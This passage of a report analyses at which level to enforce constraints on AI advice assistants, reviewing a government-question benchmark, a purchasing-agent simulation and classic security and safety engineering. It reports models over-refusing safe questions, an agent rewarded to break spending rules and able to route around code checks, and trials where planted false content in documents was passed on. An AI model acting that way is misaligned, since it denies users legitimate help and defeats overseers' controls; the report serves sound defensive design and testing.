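All ten models scored higher with the harness, but they improved in different ways. GPT-5.5 began to refuse unsafe questions, and Opus stopped refusing safe ones. Phi-4's score rose slightly even though it answered three more questions that it should have refused, so a deployer who cares most about breaches would consider it worse with the harness.

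The same problem affects the claim that a small model in a harness can beat a large one. GPT-4.1-mini has the highest F1, but it missed three unsafe questions and Opus missed none. If a missed refusal does more than about 2.3 times the harm of a wrong refusal, Opus did better. Their confidence intervals also overlap widely (0.73 to 0.97 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.64 to 0.92 for Opus). With only 16 questions to refuse, Opus's zero misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%.

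Escalation was less successful. With the harness, F1 for referring questions to a person was between 0.42 and 0.57 for every model. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues take this narrow range as a sign that the harness makes models behave alike, though they note that the sample is small. But two models with similar scores behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 (F1 0.46) referred about 42 questions to find 13 of the 14 that needed a person, while GPT-4.1-mini (0.44) referred 4, all correctly, and missed the other 10. An agency would need to staff its help desk differently for each.

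### Cues from the answer key

Some of the harness's rules depended on the benchmark's correct answers. For questions labeled as needing escalation, the gate added an instruction about how to mark an escalation. In one mode, it added "Refuse unsafe requests" and an instruction to set the refusal field to yes for questions labeled as needing refusal. For questions labeled high-risk, it added cautious wording and a request for human review. At least one of these cues applied to 43 of the 146 questions.

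Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and call it a limited form of access to the answers. They argue that the added text mostly explains how to fill in the form and leaves the decision to the model. They also point out that escalation scores would have been much higher if the cues had determined the answers. That is a reasonable reply about escalation, but an instruction to refuse is a strong hint, however general its wording, when it appears only in cases where refusal is correct. In a deployed system, a classifier would have to supply the labels, and its mistakes would lower the F1 scores by an amount that can't be estimated from the study.

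The researchers then repeated the analysis on the 103 questions with no such cues. The spread of refusal rates narrowed by a factor of 5.2, compared with 4.4 before. The drop in refusals of the 56 low-risk questions stayed the same, because none of them had a cue. The researchers couldn't check the F1 gains, because every question that called for refusal had a cue.

One of the main results reversed. The researchers measured how much the models' refusals overlapped using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions both models refused divided by the number at least one refused. With the harness, Opus and GPT-5.5 both refused 21 of the 33 questions that at least one of them refused, a similarity of 0.64.

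| Average similarity between models | All 146 questions | 103 questions without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0.186 | 0.127 |
| Hybrid retrieval | 0.138 | 0.087 |
| Harness | 0.326 | 0.105 |

The harness made models agree more than they did on their own across all the questions, but less once the cued questions were excluded. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues accept that much of the original agreement came from ten models reading the same hints. They attribute the reversal partly to one pair of related OpenAI models that agreed unusually often when used alone. Leaving out that pair, one of 45, lowers the model-only average to about 0.119 and can't raise the harness average above 0.108, so the reversal remains.

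Every refusal of these 103 questions is a mistake, so agreement on them isn't desirable in itself. The reversal still matters because the researchers call agreement between models from different companies their central result and use it to argue that a regulator can swap one model for another.

The smaller test also keeps another advantage. The benchmark lists the correct sources for every question, and the harness put those sources first among the passages it gave the model. A real search tool wouldn't know which sources were correct, and having the right passage makes a harmless question easier to answer.

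### Which level the harness belongs to

The study's title and conclusions are about architecture, but in this report's terms most of the harness works at the task level. The policy gate is a program, so it reliably chooses which rule to add, but it only puts that rule in the system prompt, and the model still has to enforce it. The response contract also begins as an instruction to the model. The program that reads the eight fields flags a faulty reply but doesn't block it or ask for another.

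The source registry is an architectural restriction, but all three conditions with retrieval drew on the same collection of documents, so the registry can't explain much of the difference between the harness and hybrid retrieval. The harness differed in its added rules, its answer format and the order of its passages. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues chose to evaluate the three parts together and never switched them off one at a time.

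The study is therefore better evidence for tailored instructions than for architecture. A deployer could use the same idea in a medical assistant by having a program recognise medication questions and add the medication rule to the system prompt for that turn. Models lose accuracy when they have to follow many rules at once, and this should help, though the Flinders benchmark contains only single questions and can't test long conversations.

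The required format led models to cite sources more often, but it didn't ensure that the citations were correct. With the harness, 76.8% of replies cited a source, compared with about 60% under either kind of retrieval. An automated check found that on average only 27% of the citations were supported by the retrieved evidence. Llama 3.1 8B cited a source in 87% of its replies, but under 7% of its citations passed the check. Similarly, a medical assistant required to state "this reply contains no individualised advice" might include the statement even in replies that contain such advice.

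In a further test, the harness may have made matters worse. The researchers added false information or instructions to six government documents and tried two models, for 12 trials per condition. The models passed on the false content twice with the harness, compared with once under each kind of retrieval. Both harness failures came from GPT-5.4-mini, which reported a false fire-danger rating and gave a premium-rate phone number as a health contact. A difference of one in 12 could easily be chance, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a weaker model may trust registry sources too much because the harness presents them as authoritative. The researchers then gave the models more text to read by adding a list of warning signs to the prompt. With this list, neither model passed on the false content as fact, although GPT-5.4-mini still repeated the fire rating with a warning attached.

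### The SARC simulation

The SARC simulation tests enforcement more directly, because its checks can stop an action. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a framework for AI agents in which each rule specifies a test, the point in the agent's work where it runs, and the response if it fails. To compare this framework with other approaches, he simulated an agent that places purchase orders. As described, the simulation uses random orders and fixed rules, with no language model.

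Besanson repeated the 1,000-order run with 50 different random seeds. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, which he treats as a hard constraint. First-time suppliers needed a human review. Spending was supposed to slow once the total over a rolling 24-hour period reached €475,000. Besanson deliberately gave the agent a reason to break the rules by rewarding it for total spending.

| Approach | Large orders placed without approval | Spending overages | New suppliers not reviewed | Delay per step |
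|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the fact | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 ms |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 7 ms |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 12 ms |
| Policy code alone | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 21 ms |

The first column follows almost entirely from Besanson's assumptions. With the distribution of order sizes he chose, about 27 orders in 1,000 exceed €50,000. An audit after the fact stops none of them. He assumed that the output filter would catch 25%, which leaves about 20. The other three approaches test every order against the limit before placing it, and their entries are zero because he assumed that this test always runs and is always right. The delays are also inputs to the simulation.

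Besanson reports that workflow rules and policy code alone do as well as SARC on the hard constraint. SARC's one advantage over policy code is the 89.5% reduction in spending overages, which came from a rule that slows spending after an overage. He acknowledges that policy code with the same rule would probably achieve a similar reduction. The comparison does illustrate that a check before an action can prevent it, unlike an audit afterwards.

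The noise tests are more informative because they drop the perfect check. Let $N$ be the number of large orders, $\varepsilon_p$ the share that the test misses, and $\varepsilon_e$ the share for which the check fails to run. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected number of violations is

$$N\,\big[1 - (1-\varepsilon_p)(1-\varepsilon_e)\big].$$

With $N = 26.8$, a 10% miss rate and a 5% failure rate, this gives 3.9. Besanson's simulation gave 3.7 ± 0.6. The noise tests therefore mainly confirm the multiplication, but they also help a deployer distinguish two ways to improve enforcement. A better test reduces $\varepsilon_p$, and closing routes around the check reduces $\varepsilon_e$.

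In the formula, the remaining violations depend on the number of opportunities for violation, $N$, as well as on errors in enforcement. If the company placed twice as many large orders, it should expect about twice as many violations at the same error rates. Besanson therefore goes too far in concluding that the remaining violations depend on enforcement errors rather than on the number of opportunities. The noise tests didn't vary that number, so they couldn't have shown that it doesn't matter.

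### How far purchasing resembles advice

Requiring a physician's signature is much like requiring approval for a large order. In both cases, $\varepsilon_p$ is close to zero, and the main danger is that something bypasses the check. But we should not expect a filter to judge whether a reply contains individualised advice as exactly as a program compares an amount with €50,000.

The 25% catch rate for output filters in the simulation doesn't apply to advice systems. A purchasing agent acts through a tool, so a filter that reads its text may detect a problem only after the agent has placed the order. An advice system acts by sending text, so a filter that holds each finished reply for checking runs before the system acts.

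The simulation also leaves out over-refusal, because its exact tests never block a legitimate order by mistake and its noise tests add only missed violations. It does count referrals to people. SARC referred about 160 of every 1,000 orders, which would take 16 hours of staff time at the assumed six minutes each. A hospital that sent the same share of conversations to a nurse would need to know how many of the referrals were necessary.

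### Smaller comparisons

A small experiment for a university course compared system prompts with safety training. It used two models of about eight billion parameters derived from DeepSeek-R1, one of which had extra safety training. With suitable prompts, the other model came within 5% of the safety-trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests and refused harmless ones less often, by a factor of 2 to 10 depending on the test set. The safety-trained model refused at least 98% of the hardest harmless requests, so it was easy to beat on that measure. One model was built on a Qwen base and the other on Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The results suggest that a deployer should try a better prompt before choosing a model with more safety training, but they don't show which approach works better in general.

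Anthropic's rerun of its testers' prompts comes closer to testing the layers separately, because it added them one by one. Filters helped far more than safety training did. But the rerun never changed the task definition, and the attacks were about weapons.

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two kinds of filtering rule, separately and together, on Mistral 7B with 520 harmful prompts. One kind matched word patterns, and the other compared numerical representations of the text. Without the word patterns, the system missed a request for suicide instructions that a word pattern would have caught. The paper concludes that both kinds of rule are mandatory, but this test was run only once. In repeated runs of the full system, between zero and two prompts got through, so one missed prompt is within the normal variation. Both kinds of rule are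 filters, so the experiment compares mechanisms within the interface level.

Many deployed designs combine levels in ways that would be easy to test. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for university policies that checks a question before searching for documents, constrains the model through its prompt, and then corrects or rejects the draft answer. The system logs every intervention, so the deployer can see which check stopped a request. To find out whether a later check would also have caught it, the deployer has to switch the earlier check off, preferably in a test with no real users.

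### The design of a clean test

A clean test would use one constraint, one model and the same set of conversations, and switch each level on and off. For the ban on individualised medical advice, the settings might be these:

| Level | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Every reply reaches the patient | A filter checks each reply against the written definition and replaces advice with a fixed text |
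| Task | The prompt asks the model to answer health questions | The prompt adds the same definition and an instruction to pass personal questions to a doctor |
| Architecture | The model writes the reply | The model can only choose a passage that a doctor has approved, and software displays it |

Turning each of the three levels on or off gives eight versions of the system. The versions that combine levels need to be tested because different levels may stop the same breaches. Suppose that 40% of advice-seeking conversations contain a breach with everything off, 4% with only the task definition on, and 8% with only the filter on. The filter alone misses a fifth of the breaches. If it also missed a fifth with the task definition on, the breach rate with both on would be 0.8%. If the measured rate is 2%, the filter misses half of the breaches that remain with the task definition on.

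The Flinders study suggests several precautions. The test's labels and the identity of the correct source should be hidden from every part of the system. The model should have the same documents in every version, including the approved passages when it is free to write its own reply, so that the effect of a constraint isn't confused with the effect of access to information. Instructions about tone and caution should also be identical. Scoring should use the same method throughout and be based on the final text shown to the patient rather than on the model's statement that it has refused.

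Two scores matter most:

$$\text{breach rate} = \frac{\text{advice-seeking conversations in which the patient sees advice}}{\text{all advice-seeking conversations}}$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless questions that get no useful answer}}{\text{all harmless questions}}$$

The experimenter should report missed breaches and over-refusals separately, because F1 weights them equally. An approved passage that is correct but doesn't address the question should count as an over-refusal. Otherwise, the approved passages will look better than they are. A strict enough filter can let through the fewest breaches by blocking nearly everything, so a fair comparison would adjust the filter's threshold until the versions have similar over-refusal rates, or show the results at several thresholds.

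The harmless questions should include many near the boundary, such as how doctors usually treat ulcers. Some of the advice-seeking conversations should last several turns, with a patient who keeps asking after a refusal.

The test would need about 2,300 advice-seeking conversations for each version, or over 18,000 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% breach rate from a 1% rate. Reusing the same opening messages in every version could reduce that somewhat. People can't easily read so many conversations, so a judge model would do most of the scoring, and clinicians would check a random sample from each version, including replies the judge had passed. The judge should be a different model from the filter, or it would probably miss the same advice and make the filter look better than it was.

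The results would apply only to the model tested. OffTopicEval's one-sentence reminder greatly improved Llama's performance but made Gemma refuse most legitimate questions, so the experimenter should test at least the best few versions on a second model before recommending any of them.

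## How to choose the level for a given constraint

Nobody appears to have run such a test on an advice system, so for now a deployer has to rely on argument to choose a level. Engineers have faced similar choices in computer networks, military computing and factory machinery. Their arguments help here, though none applies fully to controlling language.

### Putting the check where the knowledge is

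Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) is about which part of a computer network should perform a given function. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A disk may return bad data, a program may copy it wrongly, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the network's own errors. The copying program would still have to read the finished file back from B's disk, compute a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the contents do), compare it with the original's, and start again if they differ. Once the program does this, a better network only reduces the number of restarts. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that a function belongs at the ends of the system, with the application, when only the application has the knowledge to perform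 it completely.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives an example of a check placed at the wrong level. A network at MIT checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that link local networks. Programmers assumed that their files were safe, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

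A filter that reads one message at a time can approve a reply that lists ibuprofen for back pain, because the patient's stomach symptoms are in last week's conversation, which the filter doesn't read. The judgement belongs with a person or system that has access to the reply, the conversation and the patient's record. In a hospital, this is often a clinician.

Partial checks earlier on are still worth having. If a network drops one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only 37% of the time, and a file of 500 less than 1% of the time. Recovering some lost messages within the network therefore avoids many restarts. Even an imperfect filter can help a reviewing physician in the same way, by reducing the number of drafts that need correction.

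The deployer also has to decide where the end is. The early ARPANET confirmed the delivery of every message, but applications found this of little use because they needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on it. Similarly, a log may prove that the hospital sent a patient the advice to come in if the vomiting returned, but it can't show what the patient did next. The end is the text on the screen if the aim is to keep unlicensed advice off it, but the patient's next action if the aim is to stop people acting on a wrong diagnosis.

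The analogy fails because the copying program can compare its copy with the original and try again. Nobody has a correct version of the advice to compare with, and once a patient has read a bad answer, that can't be undone. Someone on a crackling phone line can ask the caller to repeat a sentence, but a patient may not notice that an answer is bad. The advice therefore has to be checked just before it is sent. Saltzer and colleagues themselves call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule.

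### Making the check unavoidable

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addresses the problem of hostile users. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write programs to read files above their clearance. Anderson's panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must run on every such attempt, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

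Anderson shows how one Honeywell computer of the time failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check didn't always run. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

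A program that releases a message only after a physician has signed it can meet all three requirements. A judge model can meet only the requirement that the system always calls it, because even a small judge has billions of parameters and reads text that may sway its verdict. It makes sense for a short program to ensure that nothing reaches the patient without a verdict, and for a model or a person to give that verdict.

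In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly recommend that AI systems in general place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional methods. They concede that this is difficult when the guard itself needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car. A guard that checks advice has the same problem because it has to understand the reply.

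Anderson's monitor works from a table of which users may access which files. Such a table can settle whether the chat model may read the draft diagnosis, but not whether a reply applies the leaflet to the patient. The monitor also relies on the system having identified every user correctly. If a receptionist clears the queue from a physician's open session, the hospital's gate works as designed and releases advice that no physician has read.

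### Removing the hazard first

Machine designers deal with hazards in a fixed order. They first design the hazard out, then guard against what remains, and then warn the user. The international standards body ISO (2003) explains that measures built into the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas guards may fail or people may defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. Keyence's *3-step Method* gives the same order for the 2010 edition of the standard, and ISO's draft revision keeps a three-step method.

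Machine designers first try to remove a hazard, then guard against it, and then warn users about what remains. In an advice system, a fixed list of approved replies removes the hazard, a filter guards against it, and a disclaimer warns users about it. New York reversed this order with its MyCity chatbot, putting it online with a warning and correcting the answers later.

The task definition is hard to place in this order. It changes what the system is for, as a design measure does, but in practice it consists of instructions that the model may not follow. By the standard's reasoning, it would belong near the bottom. Yet in the Pluralistic Behavior Suite, a written policy stopped nearly all of GPT-4o's violations on single requests. The order ranks measures by how likely they are to keep working, which isn't the same as how much they achieve under ordinary conditions. The same policy failed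 far more often against an adaptive attacker, so the low ranking seems right in that case.

The analogy also fails because a machine's hazard is usually separate from its purpose. A designer can remove the gap that traps fingers from a press, and the press will still stamp metal. In advice, the same sentence is often both useful and dangerous. "Stop taking that medicine today" may save one patient and harm another. A press operator is also unlikely to go and use an unguarded press elsewhere, but a patient who gets no answer can open another chatbot in seconds.

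### Two recent placement rules

Besanson, who compared several ways of enforcing rules in a purchasing simulation, ranks four places to put a constraint on an AI agent. This report adds the medical examples.

| Host | Example in a patient-facing assistant | Strength | Besanson's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Never state a dose" in the system prompt | Weak | It depends on the model's compliance |
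| Orchestration | Code that sends every draft to a filter | Medium | An agent may find a path around the code |
| Tool | A messaging tool that rejects unsigned advice | Strong | An agent can't get around a tool that refuses |
| Outside policy | A hospital gateway that blocks access to prescriptions | Strongest | It runs outside the agent altogether |

His rule is to place each constraint at the lowest level on this scale that suits its kind. A preference about tone can stay in the prompt, but a hard constraint must never be placed only there. A check on a hard constraint should also run before the action whenever possible, because a check that runs afterward can prevent only the next action.

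Besanson also explains why a penalty during training can't replace such a check. Suppose an action earns a reward $G$ unless it breaks the rule, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and costs a penalty $M$. A system that maximises reward prefers this action to doing nothing whenever

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the system accepts any risk of a breach below about 0.1%. Raising the penalty lowers this limit but never to zero. The formula shows that a finite penalty allows a large enough gain to outweigh a breach, whereas a hard constraint is supposed to rule the breach out. The formula can't predict how often a real model will break a rule.

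Xu and colleagues would decide whether to guide the model, enforce the constraint or verify the result according to how binding the constraint is and how serious a violation would be. They don't rank the places where a constraint can be put. In their education project, syllabus documents guided the model as it wrote marking criteria, and the system then checked those criteria against established principles of assessment.

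Besanson and Xu et al. agree that a prompt alone is not enough to enforce a hard constraint, but they disagree about what kind of check to add. Besanson wants checks that a program can run in milliseconds, such as whether an amount is within a range or a document came from an approved source. He calls a check that uses another language model "structurally suspect", because it doubles the delay at each step and is as unpredictable as the model it checks. Where a check has to interpret language, he would distil it into a deterministic classifier or rule. Xu et al. accept less exact checks, such as the independent evaluator in their healthcare project.

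For advice, Xu and colleagues have the stronger argument. No range check can detect "your pain comes after meals, so this is probably an ulcer", and a deterministic classifier that misses this sentence will miss it every time. Besanson himself says that output filters suit systems that only generate text. But he is right to worry that a judge may share the model's weaknesses, and this applies to g-AMIE, where the same underlying model writes and checks the replies.

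### A procedure

These arguments lead to seven steps.

1. Write the constraint so that two people can test it. Give both of them the same 50 conversations and see whether they agree on which ones break it. If they often disagree, rewrite the constraint or give the judgement to a named professional. Expect to revise it later as well. In Xu and colleagues' auditing project, the first model's results showed auditors that their criteria for financial distress had combined short-term cash problems with long-term decline.
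2. List what someone must know to recognise a breach. It may be a single reply, the whole conversation, the patient's record or months of use. The main check has to sit where all of this is available.
3. Ask how bad a breach would be, and how long anyone would have to undo it.
4. Ask who can change each level and who answers for a breach. Whoever answers for it should be able to veto changes to the level that prevents it.
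5. Choose a main level, then a backup that fails for different reasons.
6. Test the two levels separately and together.
7. Test again after every change of model or vendor.

The fourth step is easy to skip, because people can weaken a constraint without touching its wording.

| Part of the system | Who can usually change it | How the constraint may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | A new version follows the same prompt less closely |
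| System prompt | The deployer's staff | Someone adds rules that compete with the old ones |
| Filter | The deployer or a vendor | Someone raises the threshold after complaints |
| Routes and tools | Engineers or a vendor | A new feature sends text by an unchecked route |
| Human review | The reviewers and their managers | The queue grows and reviewers skim |

Tessa belongs in the fourth row because the vendor changed how the chatbot produced replies, and the charity had to answer for the result. Besanson recommends recording an owner, an approval, an effective date and a history for every rule and threshold. This also helps when a law changes, since a system can keep perfect records of its compliance with an outdated rule.

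Testing has limits, too. Anderson warns that when expert attackers fail to break into a system, its security is still unknown. That is a little too strict for ordinary patients, whose questions a deployer can sample. But suppose a hospital handles 50,000 dose requests a year and can tolerate one breach. To show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below one in 50,000, it would need about 150,000 test conversations without a breach. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that very high confidence also requires understanding how the critical parts work. A hospital can understand a short program that checks signatures that well, but not a language model.

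### How quickly a reviewer must answer

A reviewer can prevent harm only by acting before it becomes irreversible. Besanson calls the available time the reversibility window and compares it with the average wait in the reviewers' queue. If $\lambda$ cases arrive each hour and each of $c$ reviewers can handle $\mu$ an hour, the average wait is

$$W_q = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda},$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that a new case has to wait at all. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and vary in length in a standard way.

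Suppose an assistant refers 10 conversations an hour to a nurse who can handle 12. She is busy five-sixths of the time, and the average wait is 25 minutes. A second nurse would cut the wait to about one minute. Better instructions to the assistant might instead halve referrals, which would cut the wait to under four minutes with one nurse. Besanson argues that an overloaded team gains more from halving its referrals than from hiring. That is plausible when a large team adds one person, but here a second nurse shortens the wait more. She presumably also costs more than a new prompt.

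If nobody can respond in time, Besanson wants the system to deny the action. This is a safe default for a purchase order, but silence may be the worst outcome for a patient who is vomiting blood. In that case, the assistant should immediately show the general text about urgent symptoms and hold back only the individual part of the reply.

### The arithmetic of dependent layers

Suppose that the instruction in the system prompt fails on 10% of requests for forbidden advice, the filter misses 5%, and a human reviewer misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is

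$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0005,$$

or 0.05%. But requests that defeat the instruction are probably awkward in some way, and the filter may find them awkward too. If it misses half of them, the share becomes

$$0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.005,$$

or 0.5%, ten times as much.

Separate tests can't distinguish these cases. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 defeat the instruction and the filter misses 50. In the dependent case, all 50 of the filter's misses are among those 100, and the filter catches only what the instruction would have stopped anyway plus half of the rest. It still scores 95% when tested alone. The correct calculation uses each layer's failure rate on what has already passed the others:

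$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(I)\,P(F \mid I)\,P(R \mid I, F),$$

where $I$, $F$ and $R$ stand for failures of the instruction, the filter and the reviewer.

| Assumption | Past the instruction | Past the filter | Past the reviewer | Breaches per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 50 |
| Filter misses half of what defeats the instruction | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 500 |
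| Reviewer also misses half of what remains | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 2,500 |
| Reviewer misses everything that remains | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5,000 |

All four rows are consistent with the same individual failure rates of 10%, 5% and 10%. The third row is plausible, given how often the dermatology physicians gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

A deployer may therefore do better with a filter that misses more requests overall. A filter that misses 20% of requests, whether or not the instruction has failed, lets through 0.2% after review, compared with 0.5% for a filter that misses 5% overall but half of the difficult ones.

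Layers tend to fail together when they share an underlying model or a written definition, or when they lack the same information, such as last week's conversation. If a shared definition leaves out false reassurance, both the instruction and the filter will allow it. A second judge with the same prompt therefore adds little, while an exact rule, a different model or a person who reads the transcript before reading the draft is likely to add more.

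Extra layers also block more harmless questions. If the instruction makes the model decline 2% of them and the filter blocks a different 1%, the system leaves 3% unanswered. Layers that fail for different reasons will often block different harmless questions too, so a deployer has to count refusals across the whole system.

### Three constraints

The procedure puts different constraints at different levels, even within one medical assistant.

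| | No individual drug doses | Cite only official sources | Do not foster dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to recognise a breach | The reply, the conversation and sometimes the record | The reply and a list of sources | Months of use |
| Time to undo the harm | Perhaps less than an hour | Usually days | Months, if at all |
| Main level | Architecture | Interface | Task |
| Backup | A filter that reads the whole conversation | A search tool that opens only listed sources | A count of long-term use, kept outside the chat |

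A testable version of the dose constraint is: *No text may give this patient an amount, a frequency or a change of amount for a medicine unless a physician or pharmacist has signed it.* Since the harm can be quick and permanent, the model shouldn't write about doses at all. The system can send every question or draft that names a medicine to separate software, which shows either an approved leaflet word for word or a signed message. The list of medicine names is long but finite, so a program can check text against it in milliseconds. This routing rule covers far more than doses because "names a medicine" is much easier to test than "gives a dose".

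The drawback is that an assistant like the Sichuan chatbot, which often brought up medication, would send most of its drafts down the restricted route. The task definition should therefore also include an instruction not to bring up medicines unprompted. Users can still find answers to many questions in a leaflet. If it lists paracetamol doses by age, a parent can find the row for a three-year-old without the model choosing it.

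The list would miss misspelled drug names and remarks like "take another of the white tablets". A judge model that has read the conversation may catch these. It is reasonable to use both, since the list fails when a name is missing and the judge fails when the meaning is subtle. But both could miss a vague remark about an unnamed tablet, so the joint test should include plenty of these remarks.

The constraint on sources is easier because a program can check it from the finished reply. The model supplies only a document number, and software looks up the number and adds the title and link, so an invented address can't appear. If the number isn't on the list, the filter blocks the reply. This interface-level rule can be right every time, and the harm from an occasional failure is usually small enough that no physician needs to approve each citation. The search tool is a backup against unofficial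 material, but it relies on the same list as the filter. If someone adds a bad document or forgets to remove a withdrawn guideline, both fail, so someone needs to be responsible for maintaining the list.

A reply can also cite an official source that doesn't support it, as happened with most citations in the Flinders harness. This breaks a different constraint, which a list of official sources can't enforce. Xu and colleagues' healthcare system had to declare the evidence from the patient's record, and any relevant guideline rule, that supported each item in a care plan. Items without declared support stayed visible for review. A patient-facing assistant could use a judge model to check whether each cited passage supports its sentence, and a person could check a sample.

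Dependence is the hardest of the three to test, because a conversation that fosters it may contain no reply that anyone would block. Neither a filter nor a physician's sign-off can prevent it, so the deployer has to change what counts as a finished answer. The task definition might say: *An answer is finished when the user knows how to check it, or how to decide alone next time. Do not flatter the user or invite them to return.* Models will follow this imperfectly, but that matters less than it does for doses because one lapse does little harm.

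The deployer could test the instruction by applying it to a random half of its regular users and, after three months, asking both halves to make some ordinary decisions without the assistant. Choosing the prompt by thumbs-up ratings would be a mistake because users in the Claude.ai study rated potentially harmful conversations above average.

The backup could be a program outside the chat that counts how often someone asks for help with the same kind of decision, and offers an appointment or a short guide when the count gets high. It shouldn't cut anyone off, because it can't distinguish a dependent user from someone with a chronic illness and good reasons to ask. It also needs months of records. A deployer could clear the model's memory between sessions to limit the model's influence and still keep the count, but would have to tell users that the service tracks how much they rely on it.
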